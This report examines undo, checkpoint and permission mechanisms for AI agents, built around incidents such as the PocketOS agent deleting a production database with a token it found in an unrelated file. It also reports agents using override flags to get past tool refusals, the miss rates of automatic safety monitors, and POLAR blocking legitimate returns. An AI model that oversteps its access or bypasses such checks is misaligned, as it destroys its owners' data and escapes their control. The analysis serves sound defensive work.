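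Adding a condition to the undo can prevent some of these losses. Suppose an agent wrongly changes a price from 10 to 12, and a colleague then changes it to 15. Undoing the agent's change by writing back 10 would erase the colleague's correction. To avoid this, the undo can write back 10 only if the price is still 12. Otherwise it leaves the price alone, and someone has to decide what it should be. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an undo with this kind of condition preserved the later value every time.

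### Planning the undo before approval

POLAR, the system that Kang and colleagues built, looks for a way to undo an action before allowing it. A person first records how the effects of each tool can be reversed. The system then works backwards through the agent's proposed calls, looks for an inverse of each one and gives it a score from 0 to 1. Exact inverses score highest, and compensating actions lose points for fees or other losses. Actions that use something up for good or have effects outside the system score 0. The score of the whole sequence is that of its weakest step:

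$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u).$$

POLAR blocks the calls if the score is below 0.80 or if it can't find a complete sequence. Suppose the recorded confidence in a compensating action is 0.95. With a loss of 10%, the step scores $0.95 \times 0.9 = 0.855$ and passes, but with a loss of 20% it scores 0.76 and fails. The sequence's score is the lowest of its step scores, so it doesn't account for the number of steps. If the scores were independent chances of success, ten steps that each scored 0.9 would all succeed only 35% of the time, but the sequence would still score 0.9 and pass.

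The main work in using POLAR is describing the tools, and POLAR adds no model calls. It doesn't save data for later recovery, though, and never ran the undo sequences in the experiments.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task reward improved in only eight of the eighteen combinations of model and company. Four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on the airline tasks, but gpt-oss-120B's reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213 in the shop, where POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges even though these are reasonable requests.

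In another test on the airline tasks with one model, the full POLAR system raised the reward by 0.080. A version that had almost no usable ways to undo changes, and so blocked nearly all of them, raised it by 0.087. The gain may therefore have come only from refusing more often, not from the search for an undo. The reward also measures completed tasks rather than prevented harm, so there is still little evidence that POLAR makes agents safer.

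### Checkpoints and rollback

A system can instead save everything within a certain boundary and restore it later, without knowing how to reverse each action. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's conversation and working folder every time the agent calls the language model. When the agent decides it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The system restores that checkpoint's conversation and files and adds the note. This requires saving a new version of the folder at every model or tool call, and writing 150 to 300 lines of code to connect each kind of agent software.

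They tested this on 82 long engineering tasks. After each unsuccessful submission, the agent learned the first requirement it had failed to meet.

| Strategy | GPT-5.4, tasks completed | GPT-5.4 mini, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on from the present state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start again with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Carry on, with a second model blocking unsafe actions | 34.1% | 36.2% |
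| Return to a chosen checkpoint | 87.8% | 51.2% |

In one task, an agent had to repair a software library and catalogue some image files, six of them deliberately malformed. With the wrong setting, its cataloguing program overwrote the six with valid images. An agent without checkpoints could not recover the originals, and one that started again lost its finished repairs. The agent with checkpoints went back to its state before the cataloguing and completed the task.

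Restoring the conversation without restoring the files lowered GPT-5.4's task completion rate to 43.9%, from 62.2% with no rewinding. A partial undo can create a false belief about the environment. In this case, the restored conversation described the files as they had been earlier, but the folder still contained changes from the abandoned attempt.

These are good results for recovering from failure, but an outside checker alerted the agents when they failed. In ordinary work, a mistake may go unnoticed until the checkpoint is gone. The tasks also involved many operations that the tools themselves can't reverse, which favours checkpoints. AgentRewind restores only the working folder, so it can't undo a network request. It also doesn't save files such as `.env`, which often hold passwords, so it can't restore them if the agent deletes them.

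Planarian covers more. Between tool calls, it briefly freezes the agent's *sandbox*, the isolated space where its commands run. It saves the files and the memory of running programs, and records how many remote requests the agent has made. To roll back, it runs the compensating actions for database requests made after the save, in reverse order, then restores the files and programs. Unlike AgentRewind, it keeps the whole conversation and adds a description of the restored state, so the agent still has a record of its failed attempts.

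It saves only what has changed since the last checkpoint, often while the agent is waiting for the model's reply. Guo and colleagues found that this increased completion time by 1% on system administration tasks and by at most 3% on software configuration and database tasks. Saving full copies added 20% to the administration tasks and 59% to the configuration tasks. The researchers replayed recorded runs, so they measured how much time checkpoints add, not whether an agent would notice its mistakes soon enough.

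Agents that could return to checkpoints also scored 15 times as high in a Mario game and 1.4 times as high in *Flappy Bird* and a simplified *Minecraft*. Part of the gain may have come from the way taking checkpoints changed the games' timing, since scores rose somewhat even when agents couldn't go back.

Planarian's consistency guarantee assumes that nobody else changes the part of the remote service that the agent uses. That assumption is reasonable for a test database but not for one that a whole company shares. Planarian's prototype also compensates only database commands, so a payment service or a calendar would need its own rules.

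### Changing things and only reading them

All this machinery is unnecessary for actions that change nothing. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, measured how much more the other actions matter. They compared agents' runs on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks, with correct solutions, and counted how many more or fewer changes and reads each agent had made. They then estimated how the odds of success changed with each additional mismatch:

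| Model and task | Odds multiplied by, per mismatch in changes | Odds multiplied by, per mismatch in reads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5, airline | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-Thinking, shop | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-Thinking, airline | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, shop | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, airline | 0.04 | 0.81 |

If an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task (odds of 4 to 1), one mismatch in an action that makes changes cuts that chance to about 14%, while one in an action that only reads data cuts it to 76%. These estimates use the figures for Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks.

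Part of this difference comes from the scoring. τ-bench scores a run largely by the final contents of the database, so an extra change is likely to cause a failure even if it would be harmless in practice, while an extra read leaves the database unchanged. Counting actions also doesn't detect a refund to the wrong customer if the agent makes the right number of refunds.

Cuadron and colleagues then added checks before steps that made changes, which were only 14–18% of the agents' steps. A second model reminded the agent of the relevant rules, described the proposed change in plain language and asked the user to confirm it. On a corrected version of the airline tasks, Qwen3-Thinking's success rate rose from 58.0% to 68.0% with the reminder, 68.7% with the confirmation and 78.7% with both. On the corrected shop tasks, it rose from 66.9% to about 80% with either check alone, but only to 77.7%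 with both.

Stronger models gained less on the corrected tasks, and two of the shop results were slightly worse with the checks. Another language model played the user, whereas a real customer might approve a request without reading it. The results support checking changes more carefully than reads, but they don't show which changes need a check, because SABER asks for approval of an edit that anyone could reverse just as it does for a final payment.

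### A file, a database row and an email

Suppose an agent has to close a former customer's account but confuses it with an active customer's account under a similar name. It deletes the active customer's contract from a shared folder and their row from a database, and sends an email saying the account is closed.

| Action | What must exist beforehand | Undo | Where the undo ends |
|---|---|---|---|
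| Delete the file | A copy that the agent can't delete | Copy it back | The copy expires, or a colleague has saved a new file under the same name |
| Delete the row | A copy of the row and of any linked rows that disappear with it | Cancel the transaction before it commits, or put the rows back later | Another program has acted on the missing row |
| Send the email | A delay before the mail server sends it | Cancel it during the delay | The message reaches the customer |

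If someone notices within twenty seconds and the mail server holds messages for a minute, all three actions are reversible. After an hour, the company can still restore the file and the row, but the customer has read the email. The company can send a correction and an apology, but these only compensate for the email, because the customer may already have called a competitor. Waghmare and Sufi rate deliberate messages to outsiders as irreversible even if the sender can delete them afterwards.

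A deletion can stop being fully reversible even if the backup is intact. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's row from a database, and overnight a billing program finds no such customer and cancels their standing order with a supplier. Restoring the row from the backup the next morning won't restore the order.

With little extra work, the agent could have avoided irreversible steps by moving the file to a holding folder, marking the row as inactive and leaving the email as a draft until someone had checked the account. Marking the row as inactive would still have needed care, because the billing program might treat an inactive customer like a missing one.

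### When the label is wrong

Whether an action is reversible depends on the environment, and an agent can be falsely certain that it is. A backup on the same disk as the data is lost if the disk fails. A backup that the agent can delete with the same password as the original may be lost along with it, as happened at the company PocketOS in a case described in the next section. If someone outside has already read a message, deleting it from the server doesn't undo that.

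Even standard undo commands don't work in every situation. Git, a widely used program for recording versions of files, stores each version as a *commit*. In their draft, Waghmare and Sufi rated committing as restorable because a documented command reverses it. In their tests, the command worked for ordinary commits but lost part of the record of an unfinished merge of two versions. When a colleague had since added another commit, it removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

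Closing a browser tab was just as unpredictable. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. All three lost unsaved text in a rich-text editor.

The mistaken belief that leads an agent to take a harmful action may also prevent the action from being undone. For example, the in-house tool discussed earlier deletes files when an agent asks for a trial run. If the safety system saves files only before actions it classifies as changes, and, like the agent, it classifies a trial run as changing nothing, it saves no files before the deletion. In the formula at the start of this section, $u$ must therefore be the chance that repair works *when the agent is wrong*, which may be much lower than the chance that it works in general.

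Saving a checkpoint before every action avoids this failure because nobody has to predict what the action will do. This is a strong reason to prefer routine checkpoints wherever they use few resources, as Planarian's seem to. But checkpoints protect only what is inside the boundary, so a command that unexpectedly sent the files to another company would still be irreversible.

A company can test an undo before relying on it. The test should start from the worst damage the agent's access allows, including the deletion of every backup it can reach. It should then check that the mistake is gone and that later work by other people is still there. Thirty successful recoveries in a row are compatible with a failure rate of about 10%, by the rule of three, and they are weak evidence about situations the tests left out.

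## Permissions for agents on live computer systems

An agent on a live computer system can do whatever its permissions allow, and its owner may not know how much they allow. A coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to run their business. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The founder and the hosting company have both published accounts, so readers can follow the deletion step by step.

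### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Jer Crane, says the agent was the one built into the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in *staging*, a copy of the system where developers try out changes. Staging and *production*, the live system that customers use, both ran on Railway, which rents out servers and storage.

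The agent came across a login credential that didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a *volume*, a virtual disk at Railway. To do so, it needed an API token, a string of characters that Railway's servers check to determine what the sender may do. It searched and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains, but it worked for every operation in the account. The agent sent a single request, and the production database was gone nine seconds later.

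| What happened | Limit that was missing |
|---|---|
| The agent hit a credential error and chose its own repair | A rule, enforced by software, that it stop and ask when it is locked out |
| It searched other files and found a token | A boundary around the files it could read |
| It used a token meant for web domains to delete storage | A token that only works for its own job |
| It took the volume to belong to staging alone | A check of which environment used the volume |
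| It sent the deletion request | A confirmation that the agent couldn't give itself |
| Railway's server carried out the request at once | A delay during which someone could cancel it |
| The backups disappeared along with the volume | Backups that the same request couldn't touch |

Several of these limits would probably have been enough on their own. PocketOS had written safety rules for the agent, but nothing in the software enforced them.

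The evidence for the mistaken belief about staging is weaker than for the other steps. It comes from the agent's reply when Crane asked why it had deleted the volume. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This reply is generated text, not a record of what led to the request, though Crane calls it a confession. Some of it can be checked against other facts, such as that nobody had asked for a deletion. The guess can't be checked, though it fits an agent that was working in staging and had no reason to delete live data. The text the agent wrote just before the request would be better evidence, but Crane's post doesn't include it.

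Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) describes the task as "infrastructure optimisation" and says the agent misread an instruction to clean up unused resources, but Crane's post mentions neither. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* says PocketOS could not fully recover its recent data. That was the situation when Crane wrote his post, about thirty hours after the deletion, with only a three-month-old backup to work from. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also says the customer has all its data back.

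The recovery came too late to prevent disruption. On the Saturday after the deletion, people arrived to pick up cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct them from payment histories, calendars and emails.

### Other agents that reached a live system

In July 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had emptied the live database of a personal project. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records that the agent was repairing the database's structure when it ran a command from Prisma, a database management tool. The command needs a "shadow database", a disposable one where Prisma tests changes. The agent gave it the address of the live database instead, and Prisma deleted all 22 tables. Antipov (2026), retelling the post in more detail in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Russian for "The database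 is destroyed. It is my fault"), adds that Prisma then began rebuilding the database from outdated files, so two tables missing from those files disappeared entirely. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

The evidence for the incident is one pseudonymous developer's account, which later reports mostly repeat. But Madden (2026), writing for Prisma itself in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, confirms that the tool does wipe the shadow database at the start of every run without prompting the user. He was promoting a new version that has no shadow database, so he had a reason to stress the danger of the old one, but he is unlikely to have invented it.

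It is also unclear what the agent got wrong. It may have mistaken the live database for a disposable one, or it may have known the database was live but not that the option erases whatever it is given. A label reading "production" would have exposed the first mistake but not the second.

The deletion at DataTalks.Club, an online course platform, is better attested, because its owner, Alexey Grigorev, described it under his own name in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, on his newsletter alexeyondata. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move another website to the platform's cloud provider. The agent ran a command in Terraform, a program that creates and destroys whole sets of servers and databases, and wiped the live platform and its recovery snapshots. Grigorev was later able to restore the database. Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a small setup mistake on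 a new laptop, which led the automation to treat live systems as safe to delete. Grigorev's choices also mattered. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude had advised against putting both sites on shared infrastructure, and that he thought separate setups weren't worth the trouble or the cost.

These three cases cannot show how often such mistakes happen, because people rarely report the times an agent correctly identifies a test database, but they do show that the mistakes occur with more than one tool. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also mentions an internal incident log that includes attempts to change the structure of a production database. The report separates *overeager* actions, in which an agent understands the goal but goes beyond what the user would approve, from honest mistakes about how far the damage could reach, such as taking a shared resource for a test one. In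 one of its examples, an agent hits an authentication error and starts searching configuration files for other tokens. PocketOS seems to have suffered both kinds of failure, one after the other.

Test environments can fail to contain an agent. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026.

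### Credentials that fit the task

When a request arrives, a server looks up what the attached credential permits. Let $G(k)$ be the set of requests that credential $k$ permits, and $K$ the set of all credentials that the agent can find. The agent can then make any request in

$$\bigcup_{k \in K} G(k).$$

An agent can do anything allowed by the passwords and tokens within its reach, including those its owner did not mean it to use. PocketOS intended its agent to work on staging, but the agent could reach a token for the whole account, so it could delete anything that token allowed.

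A credential can be limited by operation (only adding a domain), by resource (only one volume) or by environment (only staging). The two companies disagree about whether Railway offered such limits. Crane says Railway's tokens could not be limited in any of these ways. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, including some for a single project and environment, but that Railway's website didn't make it obvious which one to choose.

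They may both be partly right. Abdelwahab's list includes limits on where a token works, but its only limits on *what a token can do* apply to outside apps that log in on a user's behalf. The distinction matters because the token was meant for managing web domains, which normally belong to live services. A token restricted to the production environment would have suited that job but might still have been able to delete the production volume. A token that could only add and remove domains would not have let the agent delete it.

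Expiry dates on tokens help for a similar reason. Railway's newer connection for AI tools has the user log in through the browser and choose which projects the tool may manage. It then issues short-lived tokens and leaves none on the disk, so a later agent can't find one there.

Read-only access by default is another limit on $G(k)$. With a read-only credential, the agent at PocketOS could have looked up which environment used the volume but could not have deleted the volume. The protection disappears as soon as the agent finds another credential that allows writing. Read-only access also doesn't suit every job. The developer in the July case wanted the agent to repair the database, which requires write access. He could have granted that access on a copy, then applied the tested changes to the live database himself.

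### Sandboxes and trial runs

A sandbox that limited which files the agent could read and which addresses it could contact could have helped PocketOS. If the sandbox had contained only the files for the staging task, the agent could not have read the token. Even with the token, the agent could not have used it if the sandbox had blocked connections to Railway.

With the second limit, an agent still needs a narrow credential. An agent working on a staging copy at Railway may need to contact Railway, which serves staging and production from the same address. A filter that checks only addresses has to allow both or neither.

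Anthropic's engineers describe sandboxing as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Users who tire of this may switch the sandbox off, so a slightly looser sandbox that they keep using is the better choice.

A sandbox can also show what a command does before it runs for real. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that first runs a command in a sandbox and gives the approver a short report of its effects. In one case, a user asks an agent to deploy a project using a compiled program. The report shows that the program also replaces a source file's contents with a comment. In another, a routine database update also drops three tables, and the report shows the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. Claude Code's automatic check had allowed both commands, which were exactly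 what the user had asked for. After the system blocked them, the agent found safer ways to finish both tasks. For the database update, it backed up the database and ran only the script that was needed.

Half of the reports are smaller than 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the raw record, and the sandbox adds about half a second to each command that the approver allows. The two cases illustrate the method but don't show how often it works. The method does address a weakness of nearly every other check, which is that an approver who reads only the command has to guess what it does, just as the agent did.

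This would probably not have saved PocketOS, because the damage happened on Railway's servers, which a sandbox on the developer's laptop does not copy. The trial run would have deleted the database unless it was cut off from the network, in which case the report would have shown a failed connection. Remote services need their own rehearsal mode, such as Railway's "staged changes", which lists changes for the user to review before they take effect.

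### Delays and confirmations

Railway already kept volumes deleted through its website recoverable for 48 hours, but deletions through the API took effect at once. Crane publicly contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so the same delay on API deletions would have reduced the incident to a short interruption. Railway has since extended the delay to the API and to backups. Like other forms of undo, a delay helps only if someone notices the problem in time. The agent must also be unable to cancel the delay.

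The accounts also differ on the backups. Crane, quoting Railway's documentation, writes that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab writes that the request only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate copies elsewhere in case of disasters. He doesn't say which copy the recovery used. Either way, the only backup the customer could restore by itself that weekend was the old one.

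A confirmation step requires someone to approve a destructive request before it runs. Crane suggests requiring the requester to type the volume's name, or requiring approval by text message or email. Typing the name is weaker protection than approval by text message, because an agent that can send a deletion request can also type a name. It can't approve the request by text message unless it can read the messages on the owner's phone.

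Madden describes a kind of confirmation that fails with agents. When a tool refuses to run a dangerous command unattended, its error message often includes the option that overrides the refusal, such as `--force`, and an agent trying to finish its task is likely to use it. He links to a case in which a request to change one field ended with 87 dropped tables because the configuration file pointed to production. If recent versions of Prisma detect an agent, they refuse the most destructive commands until a person consents.

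The confirmation also has to show what the action would affect. The request at PocketOS identified the volume only by a string beginning "3d2c42fb". A developer who knew that the agent was working in staging could easily have approved a prompt showing that string, but would have been less likely to approve one that read "Delete the volume that holds the live customer database?"

### How well people check commands

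Developers approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's engineers put the rate at 93%, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) later gave 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. A high approval rate does not by itself mean that review is failing, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in a thousand were dangerous.

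In an experiment from the same report, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

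The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than people are with their own live data. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace these prompts with an automatic check. Even so, 13.6% is very low, and the decline over a session is what one would expect when people click through a hundred harmless prompts.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Many of those rejections are probably about design rather than safety, but they suggest that people read approval requests that are rare and worth their time. A confirmation prompt before the agent deletes a volume, which may happen once a month, could therefore work much better than one before every command.

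### How well automatic checks work

Claude Code's *auto mode* replaces most permission prompts with a second model that approves or blocks commands. Reading files and editing inside the project need no approval. For other actions, the second model first makes a quick decision and is told to block if in doubt. If that decision is to block, it reasons through the case more carefully before making a final one. When an action is blocked, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user takes over approvals.

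The second look makes the check much less annoying and somewhat less safe. In a test on 10,000 real commands from Anthropic's employees, it reduced wrongful blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 overeager actions from real sessions, it raised the share that the check missed from 6.6% to 17%. Because that set is so small, the true miss rate with the second look could be from about 9% to 30%.

Anthropic has published several miss rates, for different versions of the check and different kinds of danger:

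| What the check had to catch | Share it missed |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions from real sessions (52) | 17% |
| Clearly dangerous commands in the study with testers (1,053) | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| Artificial attempts to send out private data (1,000) | 5.7% |

The checking model did worst on the set most like PocketOS, in which an agent goes too far while trying to help. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

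In the study with testers, the automatic check missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those. Using both would have reduced the misses from 11.0% to 10.4%. A distracted reviewer adds little protection, although an attentive engineer with a good description of the effects might do far better.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work, and because a model graded the harm.

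On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, while runs started with `claude -p`, the command for unattended use, still begin with manual approval. The change is reasonable for users who would otherwise approve everything, but it would be worse for someone who reads each command carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves.

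### Observed or inferred

None of these checks asks how the agent knows that an action is harmless. At PocketOS, the deletion was acceptable only if no live service used the volume. That was the decisive fact, and the agent apparently inferred it from working in staging. A check for this could work in three steps:

1. Before a destructive request, the agent names the facts that make it acceptable, such as "only staging uses this volume".
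2. A program outside the model looks up each fact at its source, with a read-only credential.
3. If the answer is missing or different, the program blocks the request and shows the agent the answer.

The program has to run the lookup every time, because an agent that is wrongly certain would never request one. Railway keeps staging and production as separate environments, so a lookup should have taken about a second and would have stopped the deletion.

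It matters that the program gets the answer itself. Auto mode's checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the commands' results, which could contain an attacker's instructions. Anthropic's engineers acknowledge a drawback: if an agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the checking model can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. A separate lookup avoids the problem without giving the checking model everything the agent has read. Anthropic has since done something similar for one case, by giving the checking model the current state of the project's files before a command that could discard unsaved work in Git.

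An agent can check the system before acting and still act on the wrong thing. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent looks up the running jobs, picks the one with the most similar name and tries to delete it. The agent observed that the job exists but only inferred that it belongs to this user, and carrying out the request correctly depends on that inference.

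Prisma's new version has a check of this kind built in. Each database has a marker that records the version of its structure, and each change specifies the version it starts from. If the two differ, the change doesn't run. This stops a change from reaching the wrong database, as Madden says, but only if the databases have different versions. A staging database that is an exact copy of production should have the same marker, so the check would pass on either one. A marker that also recorded the environment would prevent this.

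The method's main weakness is that someone must know which facts are decisive. In the July case, the agent could have confirmed that the address was correct and still erased the database if it didn't know that Prisma wipes the shadow database. It would have had to check what the option does as well as which database the address pointed to.

### Instructions and enforced limits

PocketOS's agent had instructions, and it later quoted a rule against running destructive Git commands unless the user explicitly requests them. Crane says this rule matches Cursor's standard instructions and his own project's rules. Deleting a volume at Railway isn't a Git command, so the agent violated the rule's obvious purpose but not its wording. Crane concludes that system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives, are "advisory, not enforcing".

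An instruction can make a model less likely to try a harmful action, but a limit outside the model can block the action if the model tries it anyway. Suppose an agent wrongly tries to delete a storage volume once in 1,000 tasks, and a better instruction reduces that to once in 10,000. A company that runs 100,000 tasks can still expect ten attempts. An access token without permission to delete volumes would block all of them, whatever led the agent to try.

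*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines this difference in Claude Code, where developers write instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md and the program has built-in rules that deny an action, ask the user first or allow it. The paper counts a written instruction as enforceable by these rules only if one of them covers the same action, resource and condition without blocking far more than intended. A rule about a path can enforce "Never read the file with the passwords", but there is often no such rule for "Never change production data", because the same command may be harmless on one database and disastrous on another. This is another reason to put the limit in the credential, since each database's server can enforce the limits for that database.

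Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, argues that the part of a system that reasons should be unable to carry out actions. Instead, it should send proposed actions to a separate program, which checks them and runs those it accepts. Fokou tested the checking program by feeding it harmful actions directly, as if an attacker had taken full control of the model. The program blocked 98.9% of 280 attacks in its normal setting and all of them in its strictest. This is a sensible test because the result doesn't depend on how well the model behaves. But Fokou both designed the system and ran the test, which covered only attacks. A harmful request may be much harder to recognise when it is well formed, carries a valid token and comes from an agent that intends no harm.

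Enforced limits also fail if someone sets them wrongly. In the PocketOS incident, Railway's server checked the token and carried out the deletion because the token allowed it, as it would have for any other program. Enforcement can also have bugs. Crane cites a December 2025 incident in which a Cursor agent deleted files even though the user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". A member of Cursor's team later acknowledged a critical bug in the mode that was supposed to restrict the agent.

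Written instructions are still worth having. They can cover situations that nobody has turned into a rule, and an agent that follows them will try fewer things that the outer limits have to block. "If a credential doesn't work, stop and tell me" takes a few seconds to write, and it might have been enough at PocketOS. Crane's company had no second safeguard for when the agent disobeyed its instructions.
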